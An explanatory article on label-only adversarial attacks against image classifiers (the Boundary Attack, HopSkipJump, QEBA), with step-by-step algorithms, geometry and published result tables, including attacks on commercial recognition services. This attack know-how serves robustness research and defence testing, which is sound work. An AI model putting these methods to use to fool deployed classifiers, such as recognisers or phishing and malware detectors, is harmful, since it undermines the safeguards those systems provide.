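# The Boundary Attack and other decision-based attacks, and why their perturbations may fail to transfer

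## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model labels it differently, though a person would still give it the original label. By 2004 researchers had shown this weakness in linear spam filters. Deep networks share it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made barely visible changes to a handful of ordinary photographs, which caused the image-recognition network AlexNet to label every one an ostrich.

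An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label or label-only attack, submits inputs to the model and sees only the label returned for each one. The Boundary Attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), was the first such attack to work on deep networks and natural photographs. Decision-based attacks are good at finding small changes that fool the model they query, but how often those changes also fool another model depends largely on geometry.

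### From an image to a label

A classifier takes an input x of d numbers, computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and returns the class with the highest score as its label. Most networks also pass the logits through a softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the label.

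VGG-19 and ResNet-50, two networks on which researchers often test attacks, usually take colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1, and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A network for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, divides that space into regions, one for each label it can return. In an example from Brendel and colleagues, VGG-19 correctly labels a picture a tiger cat, but a slight, well-chosen change to the pixel values moves the point into the region for "bus".

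The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores are equal and the label changes. Its normal at any point is the direction perpendicular to the surface. In the simplest case, there are two classes and the difference between their scores is g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a fixed vector of d weights and b is a constant. The boundary is then the flat surface g(x) = 0, and w is its normal everywhere. The shortest step from x to the boundary is −g(x)w/‖w‖², which runs along the normal and has length |g(x)|/‖w‖. The boundary of a deep network curves, so the normal varies from place to place, but the gradient of the score difference still points along it wherever that difference is smooth.

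The perturbation δ is the vector from the original input to the changed one. Near a flat stretch of boundary, it can be split into a part along the normal, which moves the input towards the boundary or past it, and a part parallel to the boundary, which does neither. A perturbation with 3 units along the normal and 4 parallel to the boundary has length 5, but it moves the input no further across than a perturbation of length 3 pointing straight at the boundary.

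Most papers measure a perturbation's length with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all d squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Adding 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, to every number in the photograph gives an L∞ norm of about 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.52. Changing one number from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone gives a larger L∞ norm, 1, but a smaller L2 norm, also 1.

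Neither norm models human eyesight, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such measure does. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend norms on the narrower ground that a model that fails under small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, although resisting small perturbations does not make a model safe from that attacker.

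Some attacks, including most decision-based ones, look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The length of that perturbation is the input's minimum distance. Other attacks fix a budget, usually written ε, and look for any perturbation within it that changes the label.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label chosen in advance. The targeted problem is generally harder, because the region for the chosen label may be much farther from the original image than the regions for other wrong labels. Carlini and Wagner's results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show the difference. With one version of their attack, the average L2 length of a perturbation was 1.94 when the target was the easiest wrong digit for each image, 3.47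 when it was a random wrong digit, and 6.03 when it was the hardest. The easiest case is roughly equivalent to an untargeted attack.

### What the attacker observes

An attacker with white-box access has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a score changes with each of the d input numbers. For the example photograph, a single gradient gives 150,528 of these rates, so gradient attacks are fast, and researchers use them as the baseline for other attacks. The most important ones to compare with decision-based methods are projected gradient descent, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

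Projected gradient descent starts from a point within a fixed budget, often a random one, and takes repeated steps that raise the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model does on the true label. With an L∞ budget, each step is x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇L)), where x is the current input, α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method as a near-universal test of robustness to gradient-based attacks. It extends the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which takes only one such step.

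DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the shortest untargeted perturbation. It treats the nearby boundaries as flat, steps along the normal to the closest one using the formula above, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Because the steps tend to end on the boundary itself, the method finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

The L2 form of the Carlini and Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c·h(x + δ), where h is the amount by which the highest competing logit exceeds the target class's logit. The attack searches for the smallest constant c that still produces the wrong label. Another parameter, κ, sets how far the target class's logit should exceed the others. At κ = 0 the result tends to sit just over the boundary, and larger values push it deeper into the wrong region.

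DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ = 0 stop just past the boundary, whereas projected gradient descent can keep raising the loss after the label has changed, for as long as the budget allows.

An attacker without the model's weights may still be able to send it queries, each of which submits one input and returns the model's answer. If the answer includes scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly in some direction and measuring how much a score changes. Dividing the change in score by the change in input gives an estimate of the slope in that direction. Doing this separately for every number in a photograph would take more than 150,000 queries, so many score-based attacks sample a much smaller set of directions.

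An attacker who cannot query the target model has to run a gradient attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns, and send the resulting adversarial example to the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, mentions a malware author who wants to evade a victim's scanner but cannot test against it first.

A decision-based attack can query the model but sees only the top label, so each query gives the search a single bit, which is whether the input counts as adversarial. Far from the boundary, a small change to the input leaves the label the same and doesn't show which direction the boundary is in. The search therefore has to stay close to the boundary, and Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that this makes the problem hard. The search also has to start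 from an input that already has a wrong label, however far it is from the original. The targeted attack in *GuidedRay* (2026), for example, starts with at least one image that the model already places in the target class.

An attacker with less information about the network needs more queries. Brendel and colleagues counted the forward passes (evaluations of the network) and backward passes (gradient computations) that different attacks used to find an adversarial example for ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and the Carlini and Wagner attack used about 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes, though it needs far fewer if the attacker only wants a change too small to notice.

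In practice the categories overlap. Suya and colleagues distinguish whether an attacker can query the model from how much detail the model returns, and they note that some services return scores for only the top few classes. Hybrid attacks both query the target and use a surrogate. An attacker who sees only labels can also train a surrogate on them, as Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow did in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) by querying classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

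### Why access to the label alone matters

The practical argument for decision-based attacks is that many deployed systems return only a final decision. Xu and colleagues cite cloud vision services and biometric recognisers, and a face-recognition tool may answer only "match" or "no match". An attack that needs the target's scores or gradients cannot work against such a system.

The argument is sound, but the evidence that real attackers work this way is weaker. Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two commercial models from Clarifai. Those models returned confidence scores for the classes they identified, but the researchers withheld the scores from the attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial examples,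 whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than any optimisation. Long runs of near-identical queries may also reveal an attacker. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says that decision-based attacks can take up to tens of thousands of queries, although NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

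A second reason concerns the testing of defences. A defender can make gradients useless without making the model any harder to fool, which is called gradient masking. Defensive distillation is a standard example. During training, the network divides its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The defender then sets T back to 1, so the numbers entering the softmax are T times larger than in training. The probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, and the gradient of the usual loss nearly vanishes. Carlini and Wagner report that the defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but that their own attacks, which use the logits directly, succeeded on every image.

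Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest, so the labels and the boundary stay the same, and an attack that reads only labels is unaffected. Brendel and colleagues checked this on distilled networks. The fast gradient sign method failed outright, while the Boundary Attack still found small perturbations. They report squared length; in plain length, the median perturbation was about 8% longer than on the undistilled network for MNIST and about 52% longer for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They call the sizes "fairly similar", which is reasonable for MNIST and a little generous for CIFAR-10, but the defence did not come close to stopping the attack on either dataset.

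Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to try at least one hard-label attack on it. If an attack with less information does better than one with more, something is probably wrong with the gradients. They also report that, in 2019, the most common kind of model to defeat gradient-free attacks was one that added randomness to its answers.

### From one model to another

A perturbation found on one model transfers to a second model if it also changes the label that the second model gives to the same input. The second model is not used in the search for the perturbation.

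An attacker with only a surrogate model depends entirely on transfer, but a decision-based attacker does not, because the search runs on the target model itself. This is a large part of the method's appeal, and it is also why transfer is in doubt. The search keeps or discards each candidate according to the target model's label, so it does not favor perturbations that would also fool other models over those that exploit a quirk of the target alone.

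If the finished perturbation also fools a second model, the two models must share whatever makes it work. Szegedy and colleagues found that other networks, even some trained on different images, misclassified a fair share of the same examples, though they had thought it natural to expect the exact form of a minimal perturbation to be an accident of a single training run. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks behave in similar, nearly linear ways. Those perturbations came from gradients, however. A search guided only by labels may end at a different point on the boundary, or barely beyond it, so its perturbation may not fool any model except the one it queried.

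## How the Boundary Attack works

The Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, usually one that looks nothing like the original, and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Most other attacks start at the original image and move away from it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack suits an attacker who sees only labels, because a label is enough to check whether a new, closer image is still misclassified.

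An attacker who only moved in a straight line toward the original would have to stop at the boundary, and Brendel and colleagues note that searches along a random line leave perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those from gradient attacks. Their attack therefore also moves sideways, at a constant distance from the original, to find places where the region with the wrong label is closer to it.

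### The starting image

To start an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random from the valid range and try again if the model returns the original label. The result looks like coloured static. Foolbox, the software library that contains the reference implementation, now mixes increasing amounts of static into the original image by default until the label changes. A targeted attack can start from any image that the model assigns to the target class.

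The model may classify the starting image correctly. In one targeted run, the original was a photograph of a tiger cat and the search started from a dalmatian, which the network labelled correctly. The label became wrong only as the picture turned into a cat. The search needs only a yes-or-no test, which Brendel and colleagues call the adversarial criterion, and at least one input that passes it. An attacker might accept any wrong label, insist on one particular label, or require that the true label drop out of the model's top few predictions. For a speech recogniser, the test could be based on the share of words it gets wrong. The test does not have to be differentiable.

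### One step of the search

Let o be the original image, x the current one, and D the L2 distance between them. Two numbers control each step: δ sets how far it goes sideways and ε how far it then goes inwards, both as fractions of D. (This ε is a step size and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget that shares its symbol.) Ideally, the attack would pick a random change η that keeps every pixel value in the valid range and satisfies

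‖η‖ = δ·D

D − ‖x + η − o‖ = ε·D

The first equation sets the length of the change, and the second sets how much closer it brings the image to the original. The paper's pseudocode defines distance as the squared norm, but these formulas make geometric sense only with the unsquared norm.

Sampling evenly from all the changes that meet these conditions is difficult, so Brendel and colleagues use an approximation:

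1. Draw d independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution to get a noise vector g, scale it to length δ·D and add it to the current image: p = x + δD·g/‖g‖.
2. Project the result onto the sphere of radius D around the original: q = o + D(p − o)/‖p − o‖. The new point q is exactly as far from the original as x was.
3. Move a little way towards the original: s = o + (1 − ε)(q − o).
4. Query the model at s. If the label is still wrong, s becomes the current image. Otherwise the attack stays at x and draws new noise.

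The attack clips any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest permitted value. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), describes a version that draws several candidates at once and keeps the successful one closest to the original image.

Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given line. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the cosine of the angle between the noise and the line back to the original is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. The projection therefore makes only a small correction to the noise.

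The model's earlier answers affect the position of x and the sizes of δ and ε, but not which sideways directions the attack tries. Brendel and colleagues were surprised that such a simple way of drawing candidates worked, and suggested learning a better one from past successes and failures.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an input has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the original is at (0, 0), and the model gives a wrong label wherever x₁ is at least 1. The boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1, and its normal is horizontal. The nearest point with a wrong label is (1, 0), at a distance of 1.

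A search that began at (2, 6) and moved straight towards the original would reach (1, 3), at a distance of √10, or about 3.16. It would get stuck there because moving any further in that direction takes x₁ below 1 and brings back the correct label.

In two dimensions, the only sideways move is a turn around the original, one way or the other. A turn of φ = 0.1 radian, about 6 degrees, corresponds to a δ of roughly 0.1. Turning towards the normal gives

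x₁ = cos φ + 3 sin φ ≈ 0.995 + 0.300 ≈ 1.29

x₂ = 3 cos φ − sin φ ≈ 2.985 − 0.100 ≈ 2.89

The new point, (1.29, 2.89), is as far from the original as before, but it now lies some way inside the wrong region, so the sideways move succeeds. The perturbation can then shrink until x₁ falls to 1, a reduction of up to 1 − 1/1.2945, or about 23%. This would bring the search to about (1, 2.23), at a distance of 2.44 from the original.

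Turning the other way changes the sign of the sine terms, so x₁ is about 0.995 − 0.300 = 0.70 and x₂ is about 3.08. The model returns the correct label for this point, so the attack rejects it.

From the first answer, the attacker learns that (1.29, 2.89) is misclassified, but not that the point could move 23% closer to the original input and stay misclassified. With ε at 0.01, the attacker tries a point 1% closer and learns only that it is misclassified too.

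The rejection at (0.70, 3.08) shows only that this point is on the correct side of the boundary. An attacker who assumed that the boundary was flat could also infer that, from a starting point on it, a small enough turn the other way should succeed. The Boundary Attack discards the direction and only counts the failure in its record of how often steps succeed. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) identify these rejections as one source of the attack's inefficiency. Their method saves queries by using rejections to estimate the normal to the boundary.

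An attack that can use gradients doesn't need this guesswork. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), from the same research group as the Boundary Attack, describes an attack that also walks along the boundary but uses the gradient to find the local normal. It then calculates the step, within a fixed radius, that lands on the boundary as close to the original as possible. In the two-dimensional example, a single step would reach (1, 0) if the radius were large enough.

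### Choosing the step sizes

A smooth boundary is nearly flat over a short enough distance, so if the current point sits on it, about half of all sideways steps of that length should land on the wrong-label side. Brendel and colleagues use this to set δ. They query the model at q, before the inward move, and track how often the label is still wrong. They reduce δ if the share is much lower than 50% and increase it if the share is close to 50% or higher. The idea comes from trust-region methods in optimisation, which use a simple approximation only within a certain radius and adjust that radius according to how well the approximation has worked.

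The rule matters much more in a photograph's 150,528 dimensions than it does in two. Keep the same geometry, with the current point 1 unit from the original along the normal and 3 units parallel to the boundary. There are now 150,527 independent sideways directions, and only one of them turns the perturbation towards the normal. After a random turn of φ,

x₁ = cos φ + 3u sin φ

where u is the share of the move that goes in the useful direction, typically about 0.0026 either way. A turn of 0.1 radian costs 0.005 through the cosine, because the sphere curves away from the flat boundary. The useful part of the move typically adds or subtracts less than 0.001, so practically every turn of that size fails. At 0.01 radian about 26% succeed, and at 0.001 radian about 47% do. The price of the smaller turn is slow progress: the average success at 0.001 radian leaves room to shorten the perturbation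 by only about 0.0006%.

The attack adjusts ε in a similar way. After a successful sideways move, it tries an inward move. It reduces ε if too few inward moves succeed and increases it if too many do. Brendel and colleagues give a success rate above 25% as an example target, while Wiyatno and colleagues suggest about 50%.

How large ε can be depends on the angle at which the line back to the original meets the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, a turn of 0.1 radian from (1, 3) allowed a 23% reduction in distance. The same turn allows 8.7% from (1, 1) and only 0.5% from (1, 0.1). At (1, 0), turning either way fails, because every other point on the circle of radius 1 has the correct label. Both δ and ε therefore have to shrink as the search approaches the closest point, and Brendel and colleagues treat the attack as finished when ε converges to zero.

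In practice, the attack stops once ε falls below a threshold, which is 10⁻⁷ in Foolbox. Foolbox starts both step sizes at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5 when it adjusts them, so reaching that threshold takes at least 29 reductions. By default, it also stops after 25,000 steps. An older version, described in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, allowed 5,000 iterations with up to 25 trial directions in each. Both limits are far below the 1.2 million forward passes that the attack averaged on ResNet-50 in the original paper, so a run with default settings may well end before it converges.

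A vanishing ε means that random steps from the current point have stopped helping. The attack may still not have found the shortest perturbation, because another part of the boundary may be closer to the original input. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that the random walk is not guaranteed to converge.

### Distances compared with gradient attacks

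In 2017, Brendel and colleagues published results on networks that were standard at the time. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they reused Carlini and Wagner's small convolutional networks, with 1,000 randomly chosen validation images for each dataset. For ImageNet, they used 250 images and pretrained VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 networks.

For each image, they divided the squared L2 length of the perturbation by the number of input values, which gives the mean squared change per value. They then took the median over all the images. Smaller numbers mean that the attack found a closer adversarial example. These are the untargeted results, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

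| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

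The square roots of these figures are easier to compare, because they are proportional to the perturbation's length. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's typical perturbation was about 2% shorter than the best gradient attack's. On the other four networks it was longer, by 12% on Inception-v3, 15% on ResNet-50, 24% on VGG-19 and 28% on MNIST. It was shorter than the fast gradient sign method's on all five networks, and shorter than the Carlini and Wagner attack's on all but MNIST.

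This is a remarkable result for an attack that sees only labels. However, the comparison somewhat favors the Boundary Attack, because Brendel and colleagues left the Carlini and Wagner attack at its default settings. DeepFool, which needs much less computation, beat that attack on four of the five networks, which suggests that a better-tuned gradient attack could have found shorter perturbations. The attacks' perturbations may also point in different directions, even though their lengths are similar.

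The ImageNet perturbations are extremely small. On ResNet-50, the median perturbation typically changes a pixel value by about 0.0003, roughly a twelfth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would round away every change smaller than half a step, so the result applies to models that accept finer values than most image files contain. On MNIST, the typical change was 0.06, or about 15 of those steps.

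Brendel and colleagues also compared the Boundary Attack with Carlini and Wagner's attack alone in the targeted setting. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target was the next class in numerical order, or the first class if the image belonged to the last. For VGG-19, they chose the target at random and used the same one for both attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
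| Boundary Attack | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Boundary Attack's perturbations were longer in all three cases, by 16%, 5% and 32%. Perturbation length depended more on whether the attack was targeted or untargeted than on which attack was used. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's typical targeted perturbation was almost six times as long as its typical untargeted one.

### What the queries buy

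Most of the attack's queries go on small improvements late in the search. In an untargeted run that Brendel and colleagues illustrate, the mean squared change fell like this:

| Queries | Mean squared change | Typical change per value, in 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 95 |
| 1,229 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 12 |
| 5,601 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| 42,213 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 |

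They plotted 12 such runs on different images and concluded that very few steps are enough to make the perturbation almost imperceptible. Similarly, after about 10,000 queries in their targeted run from the dalmatian to the tiger cat, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, though the network still classified the image as "dalmatian". The run went on to more than 400,000 queries.

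Chen and colleagues later ran the attack on a larger sample, 100 ImageNet images with a 50-layer ResNet, and found slower progress. The median L2 length of an untargeted perturbation was 36.86 after 1,000 queries, 31.95 after 5,000 and 2.71 after 20,000. On the 8-bit scale, these are typical changes of about 24, 21 and 1.8 steps per value. The median perturbation at 5,000 queries was several times as long as the one in the illustrated run at a similar stage, although differences in the starting image and the code may account for part of the gap. Targeted attacks were slower still, with a median length of 40.92 after 20,000 queries, or about 27 steps per value. An attacker who wants a nearly invisible change should expect to need tens of thousands of queries for an untargeted attack and more for a targeted one.

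### Ten runs on one image

Because the search is random, two runs on the same image can produce different adversarial images. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, and it converged to two different minima. Five runs ended with a mean squared change between 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the other five between 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁷.

They describe the two distances as similar and the attack as very stable against the choice of starting point. The distances within each group do agree closely, but the perturbations in the worse group were about one and a half times as long as those in the better one. Half the runs therefore ended with a clearly longer perturbation than the attack could find. Repeating the attack from several starting points and keeping the best result would guard against this, but would take more queries. The test covered only one image, so it doesn't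 show how often searches split in this way.

### Distilled networks and commercial models

Defensive distillation did not stop the attack, but on CIFAR-10 the typical perturbation was about 50% larger on the distilled network than on the ordinary one. The distilled network's boundary may have been farther away, or the search may have been worse at finding the closest point. An attack on the logits of the same networks could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the only gradient attack Brendel and colleagues tried on them was the fast gradient sign method, which failed.

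One of the two commercial models from Clarifai identified more than 500 brands, and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Brendel and colleagues chose photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to squares, reduced them to 100 × 100 pixels and checked that the model identified them correctly. The attack succeeded if the model then reported a different brand or person, or none at all. In four of the five brand examples they show, the model no longer reported a logo, and in the fifth it reported "Warner Brothers". It misidentified all five celebrity portraits as other celebrities.

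The Clarifai models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For a few images, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the mean squared change was around 10⁻⁷, as on ImageNet. For most it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of about 8 to 25 levels out of 255 per value. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge slightly noticeable noise in some images but call most of them close to indistinguishable from the originals, which is generous for changes at the upper end of that range. The test shows that the attack can work on a commercial service, but they report no success rate or query count for it.

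None of these experiments measured transfer. Brendel and colleagues attacked the three ImageNet networks separately and scored each perturbation only on the network the search had queried. Testing a finished image on one of the other networks would have taken one extra query. They discuss transfer only in connection with rival methods that depend on it.

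## Later attacks that use only the label

Unlike the Boundary Attack, later label-only attacks use both possible answers, the wrong label and the original one, to choose the next step. Some estimate the normal to the decision boundary and move along it. Others search for the direction in which a straight line from the original image reaches a wrong label in the shortest distance.

### HopSkipJump

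HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates the normal. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from an image that already has a wrong label. It then repeats four steps:

1. Return to the boundary. The original image has the correct label and the current one has a wrong label, so the boundary crosses the line between them. A binary search queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends still have different labels, and repeats. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the recommended precision takes about 26 queries.
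2. Probe around the boundary point x. The attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and queries the points x + r·u_b. The radius r is tiny, about the distance to the original divided by d.
3. Average the answers. Let φ_b be +1 if probe b gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the original label. The estimate of the normal is v = (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b.
4. Step into the wrong region. The attack moves from x in the direction of v. In round t the step has length D/√t, where D is the distance to the original. If the new point has the original label, the attack halves the step and tries again.

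The average works because probes that cross into the wrong region keep their sign and the rest have theirs flipped, so every term points at least partly towards that region. The sideways parts point in all directions and mostly cancel.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a straight-line search gets stuck at (1, 3), on the vertical boundary x₁ = 1. With enough probes, the average at that point is close to horizontal. The first step has length √10 and reaches about (4.16, 3). A binary search back towards the original then reaches (1, 0.72), so one round cuts the distance from 3.16 to 1.23. A second round cuts it to 1.07, compared with a minimum of 1.

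The binary search always stops slightly inside the wrong region, so more than half the probes tend to get a wrong label. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average φ_b from each φ_b, which makes the estimate less noisy. They use 100 probes in the first round and 100√t in round t, so a budget of 25,000 queries allows roughly 50 rounds. Many probes can be sent to the model in one batch, which saves time, whereas the Boundary Attack has to wait for each label before it chooses its next candidate.

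Chen and colleagues also prove that if the attack had the exact normal, and its steps shrank slightly faster than 1/√t, it would converge to a point where the perturbation runs along the normal. That point may be the closest only in its own neighbourhood.

### The accuracy of the estimate

A few probes are enough to estimate the normal well in two dimensions, but 1,000 probes estimate it poorly in 150,528 dimensions. To quantify the error, suppose that the boundary is flat, that x lies exactly on it, and that each probe g_b is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Let n be the unit normal, and let S be the sum of the vectors φ_b g_b.

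Each term contributes |n·g_b| along the normal, because φ_b has the same sign as n·g_b. The absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable has mean √(2/π), so this part of S has length about B√(2/π) and squared length about 2B²/π.

Because the boundary is flat, the answer φ_b depends only on the normal part of g_b and gives no information about the probe's components in the other d − 1 directions. The component of S in each of those directions is therefore a sum of B independent Gaussian numbers and has variance B. Together, these components have expected squared length B(d − 1).

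The squared cosine of the angle between S and the normal is the first squared length divided by the total:

cos² ≈ (2B²/π) / (2B²/π + B(d − 1)) ≈ (2B/π) / (2B/π + d)

With B = 1,000 and d = 150,528, this is 637/151,165, or 0.0042, so the cosine is about 0.065 and the angle about 86 degrees. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 79,000 probes. HopSkipJump draws its probes from the unit sphere, but this makes almost no difference, because Gaussian vectors in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length. For probes at right angles to one another, Xu and colleagues derive an expected squared cosine of (2(B − 1)/π + 1)/d, which also gives a cosine of about 0.065.

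An estimate whose cosine with the normal is only 0.065 is still 25 times better aligned than a typical random direction, whose cosine is about 0.0026. How much it helps depends on how well the current perturbation is already aligned with the normal. Suppose the flat boundary is 0.1 units from the original. A perturbation made of random noise would typically have to be about 39 units long to reach it. One HopSkipJump step of that length along the estimate would shorten the perturbation to about 2.1 units after the search back to the boundary.

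The same estimate helps much less when the perturbation already points roughly the right way. From a point 1 unit along the normal and 3 units parallel to the boundary, it can shorten the perturbation by at most 1.7%, with a step of about 0.6. A step as long as the perturbation itself would make it 19% longer, because most of the step goes sideways. So the attack should shorten the perturbation quickly at first and then more slowly, and the step size matters more as it goes on.

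### Distances after the same number of queries

Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on the same images and models. They used 1,000 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. These are median L2 lengths, with the Boundary Attack first in each pair:

| Dataset and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 6.14 / 2.46 | 5.45 / 1.67 | 1.50 / 1.48 |
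| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), untargeted | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), targeted | 7.83 / 2.53 | 5.91 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.21 |
| ImageNet (ResNet), untargeted | 36.86 / 9.75 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 2.71 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet (ResNet), targeted | 87.49 / 71.99 | 82.91 / 38.79 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's untargeted perturbations were shorter after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack's after 20,000. A perturbation of length 2.30 typically changes each value by about 1.5 steps on the 8-bit scale. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's advantage had almost vanished by 20,000 queries, so there it mainly reached similar lengths with fewer queries.

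HopSkipJump's L∞ version keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient estimate. On ImageNet, it reached a median untargeted L∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries.

HopSkipJump's results against gradient attacks are mixed. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the Carlini and Wagner attack's average distance of 0.33. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues say that untargeted HopSkipJump performed comparably after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compared it with the targeted Carlini and Wagner attack, whose task is harder. Targeted HopSkipJump did not match that attack within 25,000 queries. They suggest that a targeted search can get trapped near a poor local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

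### Probing a smaller space

The formula for the cosine depends only on the number of probes and the number of dimensions. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues) reduces the number of dimensions. It follows the same steps as HopSkipJump but draws its probes from a subspace that should contain much of the normal. One version draws a small random image, 56 × 56 pixels, and enlarges it smoothly to 224 × 224. Another uses only low spatial frequencies, and a third takes its subspace from the gradients of other models. Each subspace has 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number.

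The gain depends on how much of the gradient lies inside the subspace. Li and colleagues show that the expected cosine is about 0.8·ρ·√(B/n), where ρ is the fraction of the gradient's length that lies inside the subspace and n is the subspace's dimension. A randomly chosen subspace gives no gain, because ρ is then about √(n/d), which cancels the benefit of the smaller n. But the gradients of image networks tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels, so a subspace of smooth patterns captures far more of the gradient than a random one of the same dimension.

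Li and colleagues report a ρ of 0.5 and say that the expected cosine for 100 probes rises from 0.02 to about 0.06. With those numbers, their formula gives 0.04, or 0.06 if the 0.5 refers to squared length. Either improvement is useful, because doubling the cosine by adding probes would take four times as many.

HopSkipJump and the two smooth versions of QEBA were tested in targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, using 50 pairs of ImageNet images. An attack counted as a success when the mean squared change fell to 0.001, or about 8 steps per pixel value on the 8-bit scale. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump had succeeded on 16% of the pairs and the two QEBA versions on 40% and 42%. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump had reached 84% and the QEBA versions 98% and 96%.

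A smaller subspace also excludes some perturbations, so the shortest one available to the attack may be longer than the true minimum distance.

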